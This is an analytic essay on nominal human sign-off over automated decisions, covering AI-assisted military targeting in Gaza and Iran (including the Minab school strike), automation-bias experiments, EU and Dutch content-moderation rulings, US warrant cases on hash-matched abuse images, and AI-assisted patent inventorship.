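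Both sides agree that a human approved each strike but disagree about what that human did. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call the claim that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they attribute the use of Lavender to how much certainty commanders required before a strike. But that does not show that the officers did more checking. According to the NZ Herald, reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been obtained, so a commander might not have known that a target came from software.

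The six accounts are consistent and come from people with direct knowledge, so they are good evidence that some review was a formality. They are weaker evidence of how common this was, because without approval logs outsiders cannot tell how many officers worked as the sources described, or for how long.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to a Pentagon programme founded in 2017. The system shows satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one screen, suggests and ranks targets, and lets staff plan a strike in minutes rather than hours or days. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven in an Army corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

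The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that with Maven's help they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. A thousand strikes a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each approval could have taken longer because many people worked in parallel and staff had prepared many of the targets long before. Still, former officials told O'Connor that the software largely worked as designed and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up.

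### The Minab school: what is established

On the first morning of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 people who died there, 123 of them children. A UN fact-finding mission gives the same totals. Early Iranian reports gave a death toll of 168, which a local prosecutor later lowered to 156.

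The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's military. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website, according to Air Force Times.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) cites an official who told reporters that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault. The UN mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The American government has not formally accepted responsibility. The head of US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. President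 Trump said in June that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think "it was us", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### The Minab school: what is reported and what is open

News organisations, citing mostly anonymous sources, agree that one cause was outdated American records, which still listed the school as a military facility. According to a Los Angeles Times report described by The Decoder, an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but no one saw the note and the systems involved did not share data.

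Accounts conflict over AI's role in the deadly strike on a school in Iran. In March, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people rather than AI, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They thought the site probably came from a target list that Central Command had built over decades and that military lawyers scrutinised. Human reviewers should have checked it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones like this.

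People involved in the Pentagon's internal review later told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day and that some Central Command personnel trusted its recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. CNN's sources said senior commanders ignored warnings out of "expediency" because they did not want to delay the target lists, according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026).

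These accounts may all be partly right. People left the record out of date, Maven passed the error on as a recommendation, and hurried reviewers accepted it. If so, checking the recommendation against the military's own database would not have caught the mistake, because both contained it. A reviewer needed evidence from outside the database, such as a comparison of old and new satellite images. Albergotti points out that an internet search could have revealed the school, and that AI might have done this better than the people did.

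The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November 2026. Several questions about the sign-off remain open:

- Would commanders have struck the site anyway, without Maven's recommendation?
- Who reviewed it in the last two days, what did they see, and how long did they take?
- Did anyone ask for an automated comparison of satellite images, which was available for suspicious targets?
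- Did Claude, the Anthropic language model that worked alongside Maven, contribute anything to this target?

David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a human made the final decision. Even if the Pentagon confirmed this, all of these questions would remain unanswered.

Even this much emerged only after a recognisable missile destroyed a school and journalists reported on it for months. Egypt Independent reports that investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, and that officials then wanted to look further into failures going back years. Meanwhile, Central Command has changed Maven to flag inconsistent intelligence and has strengthened the review before a strike. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, Maven still cannot correct outdated entries in the military's main databases.

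### Earlier strikes with Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, found no evidence that AI had reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where American special forces began using Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Civilian harm there increased after AI was introduced, although supporters of military AI expect it to protect civilians by making targeting more precise.

That increase does not show that Maven caused the harm. The number of strikes that involved Maven is still classified, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes with and without it. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before the software arrived. The results count against the claim of a large, visible benefit, but they cannot show whether the people approving strikes checked the software's output.

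Shabibi describes an incident in Syria in 2019 that shows how identification can go wrong after a correct detection. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home. Both friends died. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection gave the commander no information about who was inside. The American military rejected Barakat's claim.

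### Soldiers who distrusted the software

Experiments with military personnel suggest the opposite of the accounts of Gaza and Minab. The largest study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

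*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The results showed no evidence of automation bias.

This finding seriously challenges legal scholars who assume that soldiers will defer to a machine. The sample was large, and the participants came from the same military that used Lavender. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly found that European recruiters and bankers followed useful AI advice only weakly.

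However, the comparison is between two sources of advice, and an officer who trusts software less than people can still approve most of what it proposes. Suppose officers approve 80% of strikes proposed by colleagues and 70% of those proposed by software. They are averse to the algorithm, but many of its mistakes will still get through. A preference for human sources does not show how often officers approve wrong targets, which determines how many mistakes they catch. More detail closed the gap, making participants as willing to strike on the software's information as on an officer's, but this is an improvement only if that trust is warranted.

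### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues measured how people respond to wrong advice. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education. The comparison group came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which was the basis of Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

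Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, usually received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong, and described its source as either well tested or still in testing. The main results cover the easier rounds, in which all the features needed for a correct answer were at least partly visible.

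| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the source was well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference. A good reviewer should behave this way, and the result suggests that training may help. But the cadets differed from the public in many other ways, and they answered three years later, after chatbots had become common. They were also much better at the task than the public,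 who did barely better than chance during practice, although the cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

The figures for rejecting correct advice probably overstate aversion to the AI. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 of those rounds should have had it. The analysis covers 516, which suggests it includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. It counts cadets as following advice only if they switched answers. A cadet who kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with would therefore count as rejecting correct advice, and one who kept a wrong answer that the AI agreed with would count as correctly rejecting wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

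Rejecting a machine's output can also kill civilians. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

### Whether the experiments answer the field reports

Neither experiment reproduced the working conditions that Lavender's users described. The whole West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, while one of Abraham's sources recalled approving dozens of targets a day during a war. His sources also described superiors shouting at them for more targets. Participants in the experiments had no long queue or quota, and they didn't have to explain a refusal to a commander. The cadets also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer working through a list starts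 with the software's answer.

The difference depends on what evidence the reviewer can see, as well as on time. The cadets had even less time than the reported 20 seconds and still resisted most wrong advice, because the evidence they needed was in the picture. An officer cannot tell from a man's name whether the man is a militant. Even twenty minutes would help only if the officer could use them to examine the underlying intelligence.

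The experiments are good evidence against the idea that soldiers naturally defer to machines. They can't refute the reports from Gaza, because an organisation can get its staff to approve outputs they distrust. Shereshevsky urges caution about a single study and calls for more research on the conditions that make people rely on AI.

The field reports cannot establish that officers showed automation bias, because that would require knowing what they would have decided without the software and whether they had evidence that it was wrong. Abraham's sources describe an army that measured the error rate, accepted it and told officers to go ahead. An officer who then approved each name in 20 seconds was following a policy and may have known that the system made mistakes. Kahn and colleagues draw the same distinction, attributing errors under such orders to the military's leadership rather than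 to bias in the operator. The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024) goes further and suggests that some wartime decisions like these may be reckless or intentional rather than mistaken.

Bloomberg's sources on Minab said that personnel trusted Maven too much, which is closer to automation bias. But they made that judgment after a disaster, and the same outdated record might have misled the same people without any software. In Gaza, the sign-off could have been a formality even if no officer was biased, because the reported policy required so little of them.

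### When the proposed targets are lawful

Better checking would not address every effect of this software on civilians. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, another Israeli legal scholar, argue that it can increase destruction even if every target is lawful. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often attacked fewer targets than the law allows, partly because they could not find or process them all. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 in a day.

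A reviewer who looks only for errors would approve all of these targets. Restraint would require someone to refuse lawful strikes that were not worth the destruction, and a commander under pressure for results has little reason to refuse them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders in the Iran war had confused speed and scale with military victory.

Shereshevsky and Shany therefore suggest changing what the approver may lawfully accept. One option is to presume that a strike assisted by such software is illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another is to allow strikes that harm civilians only when the target is high-value. Either rule would give the approver a definite reason to refuse. But armies would have to agree on what counts as high value, and defenders might respond by placing more of their forces among civilians. The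 argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether armies fighting a bitter urban war would destroy less without the software.

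## Content moderation: when the law asks whether a person looked

Both sides in the dispute over Lavender agree that a human approved each strike, but on large social media platforms, nobody approves most decisions to remove a post or hide an account. Courts in Europe and the United States have therefore had to ask whether a person looked at the case at all.

### From the flag to the appeal

Software usually screens a post before any employee does. Some programs compare uploads with files that people have already identified as illegal. Others, trained on moderators' past decisions, estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. If the estimate is high enough, the software can automatically remove the post, hide it from searches or suspend the account. It sends less certain cases to a moderator. A user who disagrees can complain to the platform, and a user in the EU can also go to an independent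 dispute body or to court.

A video from Pakistan went through nearly all of these stages. In May 2023, during a political crisis, a politician called in parliament for public officials, including himself, to be hanged. A news outlet posted the speech on Facebook, where automated systems flagged it 45 times as a possible incitement to violence. One moderator found that it broke the rules, but another disagreed. Specialists at Meta, which owns Facebook, then decided to leave the video up. Its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews some of the company's decisions, agreed in 2024. The moderator who cleared the video went against the software, so at least that review was more than automatic agreement.

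Few posts get this much attention. The legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman write in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that the vast majority of decisions users could complain about are fully automated. In one three-month period they cite, YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments. Facebook had 15,000 moderators worldwide. If YouTube had employed that many people full-time just to check its removals, they would have had about 24 seconds for each one.

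Moderators often work for contractors in poorer countries, under rigid instructions and demanding quotas. Looking up the context of a post can put them behind, while agreeing with the software takes a moment. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish the median time they take to decide complaints, but this measures how long users wait, not how long a moderator spends on each complaint.

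The Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside dispute bodies available to users under the DSA, judged platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases, according to *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026). Users chose which disputes to bring, so this number cannot show how often platforms are wrong overall. It also doesn't show how many of the mistakes came from software and how many from people.

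### Two readings of Article 20(6)

The DSA allows platforms to automate the first decision on a post, but Article 20(6) requires them to decide complaints under the "supervision" of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The rule covers complaints about removals, suspensions and reduced visibility, as well as complaints that a platform left a reported post up.

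On one reading, a person must look at every complaint. The article is about decisions, and a decision seems to be solely automated if software rejects a complaint that nobody has read, however closely staff watch the system. Users also gain little from appealing one program's decision to another program.

Griffin and Stallman defend the other reading, under which staff may supervise the complaint system as a whole. They cite the word "supervision" and Recital 58, in the law's preamble, which says complaint-handling systems must be "subject to human review where automated means are used". Grammatically, the requirement for human review applies to the systems, not to individual complaints. They also argue that forcing overworked moderators to look at every complaint would mostly produce more rubber-stamping. They would still let almost anyone who loses an entire account appeal to a person.

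The recital's wording supports them, but a recital cannot override the article it explains. Article 20(6) requires supervision and also requires that decisions not be solely automated. If supervising the system were enough, the second requirement would add very little.

Their practical argument is stronger about the quality of review than about the volume of complaints. A compulsory glance at each complaint would be a nominal sign-off, and the experiments on automation bias suggest it would catch few errors that take any thought to find. Whether reviewers could do more than glance depends on how many users complain. If 1% of YouTube's removals in those three months had led to complaints, 1,500 full-time reviewers could have spent about four minutes on each, but at 10% they would have had 24 seconds.

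A platform could satisfy either reading with very little work. Under the first, a moderator could click through complaints without considering them, and under the second, a manager could supervise by only glancing at a monthly summary.

### X's argument that people designed the system

A company can also claim that an automated decision involves humans because humans wrote the rules. X, formerly Twitter, made this argument against a Dutch user, Danny Mekić, who had asked about automated decisions under the GDPR.

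On October 11, 2023, Mekić posted a link to a news article about criticism of European plans to scan private chats for child abuse material. His post included the Dutch word for child pornography. X's detection system flagged the post and restricted his account, which removed the account and his posts from search results. X did not tell Mekić about the restriction, a practice known as shadowbanning, and he found out from users who could not find him. Five days later, after a further review, X lifted the restriction because it was unjustified, again without telling him.

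Mekić asked X for his data and for the reasoning behind any automated decision, and went to court when he got only a general reply. X argued that the decision was not automated because people had set the detection system's parameters. In July 2024 the Amsterdam district court rejected this argument because no person had taken part in the decision to restrict his account (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). The court held that human intervention requires a person who assesses the restriction, has the authority to change it, and considers all the relevant information.

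If X's argument had succeeded, hardly any decision could count as solely automated, because people choose the settings of all software that makes decisions. Some decisions made by a person would also fail the court's test for human involvement. A moderator who saw only the flagged word, without the rest of Mekić's post, would not have considered all the relevant information.

The court accepted that X could restrict an account while it investigated a post, but faulted X for not explaining what it had done, even though the restriction could significantly affect Mekić, who used the account for his work. It ordered X to provide the information within a month or pay €4,000 a day. The next day, in a parallel case under the DSA, the same court found that X had not given Mekić a proper statement of reasons. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, X's help centre also failed to give users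 an effective way to communicate with the company.

X then offered Mekić some of the data if he signed a confidentiality agreement, but he refused. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions* describes how X tried to have the daily penalties lifted and lost. The court found that X could have complied with the order but had chosen to provide only limited information.

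On April 14, 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal also ruled mostly against X. By then the dispute was about trade secrets, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X had handed over notes from Guano, its internal log of actions taken on an account, but had blacked out large parts of them. The judges read the full notes and rejected most of X's reasons for hiding them, because X had described general risks without showing how disclosure to this user would cause harm. ICTRecht does not report a decision on X's argument about human design, which the district court had rejected in 2024.

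The appeal ruling could help other users find out whether a person reviewed their case, because a log of this kind may show which steps people took. The Dutch state secretary for justice, Van Bruggen (2026), told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* that the ruling applied existing law and that companies could successfully refuse access only in exceptional circumstances.

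The Court of Appeal did let X withhold employees' names, which Mekić had not wanted, and the exact times of automated actions, which people running bots could use to learn how fast X's systems respond. X only has to give the day of those actions. Exact times can be valuable evidence that someone signed off without a real review, as they were in the Reddy case. But the exception covers automated actions, so it does not settle whether a user could learn how long a moderator had a case open.

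### Meta's missing evidence

A month before the first Mekić ruling, the Ghent Court of Appeal in Belgium decided a similar case between Meta and Tom Vandendriessche, a right-wing politician. Meta had deleted some of his posts for breaking its rules on hate speech and other matters, put warnings on his Facebook page, and reduced the reach of his posts during 2021. Stolle's *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* (2024) reports that Meta demonstrated human intervention in only one of these sanctions. The court treated the others as automated because they lacked "meaningful human intervention", as quoted in BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*.

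The judges did not have to decide how carefully a moderator must look, because Meta had not shown that anyone had looked. This approach puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows who handled the case. It also gives the company a reason to keep records of human review, but a moderator could create such a record by clicking to approve a decision without reading the post.

Article 22 of the GDPR applied only to the shadowban, because losing a large part of his audience significantly affected Vandendriessche as a politician and losing a few posts did not. Meta could in principle have relied on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract, since its terms commit it to keeping Facebook safe. But that exception requires safeguards, and Vandendriessche had no way to contest the shadowban. The court awarded him damages for advertisements he had bought to reach his own followers and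 for harm to his reputation.

He also claimed that the shadowban had continued after 2021, because his posts still reached far fewer people than in 2020. Meta replied that reach depends on many factors and that it had changed how it distributed posts across the whole platform. The court found this persuasive. A user may therefore be unable to prove that a hidden restriction exists, let alone find out whether a person approved it.

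Neither Mekić's case nor Vandendriessche's involved a moderator who approved a restriction without thinking. Such an approval would probably fail the Amsterdam test, but a user would first need evidence of what the moderator did. Some users are now asking platforms to disclose at least whether a moderator was involved. In May 2026, lawyers for two digital rights groups and several organisations whose accounts Meta had blocked, many of them queer or feminist, sent the company a formal demand. According to Waag Futurelab's *What's beyond the ban?*, they want Meta to block accounts only for a serious reason that a human has established, and to tell each organisation whether a person or a machine made the decision.

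### Child abuse images and the private search rule

American criminal courts have a different reason to ask whether a person looked. If software at Google or Snapchat detects child abuse material and nobody at the company opens the file, the police may need a warrant before they open it themselves.

The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson* (2026) describes how Google detects child abuse material. A trained employee or contractor views an image or video and classifies it as child abuse material. Software then converts the file into a hash, a string of characters that identifies it, and adds the hash to a database. The software also hashes the files that users upload and checks them for matches. Federal law does not require Google to search for this material, but Google must report any it knows of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which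 passes the report to the police. Google sent 547,875 of these reports in 2020. In some cases an employee checks the user's file first, and in others the software sends the report with no human review.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the police to get a warrant for a search, but it does not restrict private companies. Under the private search rule, police may look without a warrant at what a private party has already examined, as long as they go no further. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule to a package that FedEx employees had opened and government agents had then examined again. The agents learned nothing significant that the employees had not already discovered, so they had not invaded the owners' privacy any further.

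An officer who opens a file that a Google employee has already opened is in much the same position as those agents. But when a file is flagged by an automatic match, the employee has seen only another copy, perhaps years earlier and from a different person's account. Courts disagree about whether that is enough.

### The same images, opposite rulings

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that a report from Google's software did not entitle police to open the reported images without a warrant when no one at Google had looked at them. In June 2015, the software reported four images attached to Luke Wilson's emails. Nobody at Google or the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) opened them, but a police agent in San Diego did, without a warrant. He then described the images in applications to search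 Wilson's email account and home, where officers found thousands more.

The Ninth Circuit gave two main reasons for ruling the first search unlawful. By opening the files, the agent learned what they showed, which was new and critical information. He also intruded further on Wilson's privacy than anyone had before, since no other person had viewed the attachments. The government had not proved that the images were exact duplicates of ones a Google employee had seen. Even if they were, the court held, the employee's viewing of someone else's copy would not have affected Wilson's right to privacy in his own. The court vacated his conviction.

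A California appeals court had considered the same four images a year earlier, in a state prosecution of Wilson, and found the search lawful. The facts were identical, but the two courts disagreed about whether an employee's earlier look at a matching image counted.

In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit, which covers New York and two neighbouring states, agreed with the Ninth that police need a warrant even when the match is exact. But it upheld Maher's conviction because the police had acted in good faith. The Fourth Circuit also required a warrant in *United States v. Lowers* (2026). The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had ruled in *Reddick* (2018) and *Miller* (2020) that no warrant was needed, reasoning that an exact match leaves the officer nothing new to discover.

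The Wisconsin Supreme Court sided with the police in two cases in 2026, according to Courthouse News Service's *Wisconsin Supreme Court OKs warrantless searches of potential child porn* (2026). In January it allowed police to open, without a warrant, a 16-second video that Snapchat had reported because of a software match and that no employee had viewed. In May it ruled the same way on files in a Google Photos account, although an employee had viewed those files first.

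The D.C. Circuit avoided the question on July 31, 2026. Google's software had sent 19 reports about Stephen Johnson, with about 220 suspected files. A detective opened three or four of the videos without a warrant. A prosecutor then told him to apply for one, but the magistrate judge refused to issue it because he thought it was unnecessary. The detective then opened the rest. The court assumed that his first look was unlawful but allowed the evidence because he had later relied in good faith on the judge's advice.

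Johnson's case also differed from the earlier federal ones because Google's video software flags altered copies and videos that match only in part, so his files may have included material that no Google employee had ever seen. The judges knew of no court that had applied the private search rule to an inexact match.

| Case | Had a company employee opened the user's file? | Did police need a warrant to open it? |
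|---|---|---|
| *Reddick* (Fifth Circuit, 2018) and *Miller* (Sixth Circuit, 2020) | No | No |
| *People v. Wilson* (California, 2020) | No | No |
| *United States v. Wilson* (Ninth Circuit, 2021) | No | Yes |
| *Maher* (Second Circuit, 2024) and *Lowers* (Fourth Circuit, 2026) | No | Yes |
| *Gasper* (Wisconsin, January 2026) | No | No |
| *Rauch Sharak* (Wisconsin, May 2026) | Yes | No |
| *Johnson* (D.C. Circuit, July 2026) | No | Left open |

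The courts disagree partly because looking at a file can both identify it and intrude on its owner's privacy. An accurate software match may identify the file without anyone opening it. But the first person to open a private file still intrudes on the owner's privacy, even if it contains exactly what the software predicted.

One judge in Johnson's case, A. Raymond Randolph, thought the lack of human review had no constitutional importance. He compared the software to a dog that humans have trained to detect drugs. In his view, Johnson had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the files anyway, because Google had told its users that it looked for such material and would report it. Unlike X, which claimed that the human design of its software made its decision human, Randolph thought Johnson's rights did not depend on whether a human had looked.

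### A record that nobody looked

The reports about Johnson included a note from Google that no employee had viewed his files, so anyone who received the reports could see that the detective would be the first person to open the videos. Months before Johnson's arrest, the prosecutor asked about Google's review procedures and told the detective to seek a warrant. The San Diego task force behind the Wilson case now gets a warrant whenever a company has not viewed the images.

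Most sign-offs don't provide this information. Reddy's signature and Cigna's denial letters showed only that someone had approved the result. The signature looked the same whether or not Reddy had read the scan, and patients could not tell from the letters whether a doctor had opened their file.

Google can be candid about whether an employee has looked because its report is valid either way. The law requires it to report what it knows, and "not viewed" is an acceptable answer. A Cigna doctor who recorded that they had not opened the file would be giving patients evidence that the company had broken its promise that a doctor would make the determination. If a law or contract requires a person to look, signers asked to tick a box confirming that they did would probably tick it almost every time.

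A "yes" to whether a person looked is also much weaker evidence about oversight than a "no". An employee who opened a video for a second could truthfully say they had viewed it, even if they barely registered what it showed. The difference between viewing something and thinking about it may matter less under the private search rule, which is about what a private party has already exposed, but it matters a great deal to a user who wants a wrongful suspension reversed.

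European platforms have a similar disclosure duty. Under Article 17 of the DSA, the statement of reasons they send to a user must describe any use of automation in reaching the decision. They also submit these statements to a public EU database, where they classify each decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated. "Fully automated" means that nobody looked, but "partially automated" can apply whether a moderator spent ten minutes on a post and its context or accepted the software's recommendation in a second.

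## Patents and authorship: a human name on machine-made work

American law accepts only human inventors, so a company that truthfully names an AI as the inventor gets no patent. If it names an employee instead, the patent office probably won't challenge the claim. The person who signs a patent application is claiming credit for the work, and ownership follows from that credit. Journals and courts also require a human name, mainly so that someone is accountable for what a document contains.

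### What an inventor swears

A US patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application is filed. The right first belongs to the inventor, who in most companies has agreed to transfer it to the employer. Each named inventor signs an oath or declaration that they authorised the application and believe they are an original inventor, alone or jointly, of something it claims. Under patent rules, they must review and understand the application before signing. A wilfully false declaration can lead to a fine, up to five years in prison, or both.

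Whether someone is an inventor depends on conception, which courts define as the formation in the inventor's mind of a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Under the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the inventor needs a particular solution, "not just a general goal or research plan". The solution must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research.

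Inventors therefore swear to a belief about a difficult legal question. Reddy must have known whether he had opened a scan, but a chemist who picked a molecule from an AI's list may sincerely believe that she invented it. Refusing to sign may not achieve much, because if the inventor has agreed to transfer the invention, the employer can file a substitute statement and continue the application, though it must still name a human.

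The patent office checks very little of this. It generally presumes that the people named are the true inventors, and it tells examiners to reject applications that list an AI. Cooley's *Immaculate Conception* (2024) describes earlier guidance, from February 2024, that reminded applicants of their duty to disclose evidence of improper inventorship. Examiners could then ask about inventorship even where the answer did not affect whether the invention was patentable. The 2025 guidance drops the reminder, but the duty comes from a regulation that the guidance did not change.

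### How a false inventor comes to light

Usually, someone with money at stake investigates whether a patent names the right inventors. A company accused of infringing a patent can argue that the patent names the wrong ones, and can demand notebooks, emails and testimony to prove it. In *Ethicon v. U.S. Surgical* (1998), the accused company found Young Jae Choi, an electronics technician who had worked on the patented surgical instrument but was not named as an inventor. Choi licensed his rights to U.S. Surgical, a court added him as a joint inventor, and the lawsuit was dismissed.

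An AI has no rights to license, so a challenger would have to rely on saved prompts and outputs or on what employees say under questioning. The law also requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil disputes. But the consequences for the patent owner would be worse than in Choi's case. A court can normally correct a list of inventors by adding or removing people, but if no human qualifies, it has nobody to list and the patent is invalid. Makers of generic drugs have good reason to look for such cases, because invalidating one patent can open up a large market. Most patents never reach a court, and a false claim of inventorship in one of those would probably stay hidden.

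### Two sets of guidance in two years

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested the rule by listing his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor of a drinks container and an emergency light. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that only a natural person can be an inventor. Thaler had not claimed any part in conceiving the inventions, so the court left open whether a person can patent something they invented with an AI's help.

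The US patent office's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) allowed a patent if a natural person had contributed significantly to the invention. It judged significance by the Pannu factors, a test that courts use for joint inventors. A joint inventor must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work, the contribution must not be insignificant next to the whole invention, and the person must do more than explain what is already known. A patent's claims are the numbered statements that define what it covers, and Lerner David's *USPTO Provides Guidance on Inventorship of AI-Assisted Inventions* notes that each claim needed at least one human who met the test. The office acknowledged that there was "no bright-line test".

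It also published worked examples. IPKat (2024) describes one about a part for remote-controlled cars, in which an engineer called Maverick had overseen the building and training of the AI. Maverick knew nothing of the specific problem with the part and so was not an inventor. Owning or running an AI did not entitle anyone to a patent on its output.

On November 28, 2025, a new director, John Squires, withdrew the whole approach. The Pannu factors now apply only when several people worked on an invention. Because an AI is not a person, someone who works alone with one has no joint inventor, and the office asks only whether that person conceived the invention. It treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, even when they "generate ideas".

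Patent lawyers disagree about how much the new guidance changed. Rich and Borella (2025) compare it to a "point of emphasis" in sport, where the rules stay the same and referees apply them differently. Both versions of the guidance rest on the same court decisions, and Rich and Borella attribute the change to a new administration that wants examiners to be more willing to grant patents. In *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026) call the new guidance a "significant policy shift".

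Rich and Borella are right about the courts, because the guidance does not bind courts. For someone working alone, though, the test is now harder to meet on paper, because a significant contribution to each claim is no longer enough and the person must have had the complete idea. It may be easier to meet in practice, since nobody weighs the machine's share against the human's.

### Fifty molecules and one test

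Suppose a chemist asks a model for molecules that should block a receptor involved in prostate cancer. The model returns fifty structures. She makes one, it works in the laboratory, and her employer wants to patent the molecule itself.

Under the 2024 guidance, she probably did not invent the molecule, because her request only stated a goal. JD Supra's *Significance of Inventor Contributions* quotes the principle that a prompt could count as a contribution if its writer constructed it to draw out a particular solution. Making the molecule would not be enough either, because, as Finnegan explains, merely carrying out an AI's invention did not make it patentable. The people in the USPTO's closest example, *Example 2*, went further by choosing candidates from an AI's output and then taking steps to make a structurally modified compound.

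Under the 2025 guidance, the test is whether she formed a definite idea of the molecule in her own mind. She had only a research plan until she saw the exact structure on the list. If learning it from the screen counts as conceiving it, she is the inventor, and the description of AI as a tool that generates ideas supports that view. But if a human colleague had drawn the fifty structures, the colleague would have been the inventor and she would only have tested one. The older decisions let inventors use other people's ideas on the assumption that the inventor still put the complete invention together.

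Testing an invention does not necessarily make someone an inventor. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), the case from which the patent office takes much of its definition, a drug company's scientists had the idea of using the compound AZT against HIV, and government scientists ran tests that helped show it could work. The court held that, for most of the patents, the company's scientists had completed the conception before those tests, so the testers were not joint inventors. Unpredictable fields are an exception. Patents4Life's *Patent Office Releases Role of AI in Inventorship Determinations* quotes the 2024 view that where an inventor could not reasonably expect success, conception of a compound may happen only when someone makes it. That would help the chemist if nobody could have known which of the fifty would work, although the same passage states that making something is no substitute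 for conceiving it.

| What the chemist did | February 2024 guidance | November 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for molecules that block the receptor and tested one | Probably not an inventor | Unclear; depends on whether reading the structure counts as conceiving it |
| Built the prompt around a specific chemical idea to get a particular solution | Possibly an inventor | An inventor if she already had the complete molecule in mind; otherwise unclear |
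| Substantially redesigned one of the fifty before making it | Probably an inventor of the new version | Probably an inventor of the new version |
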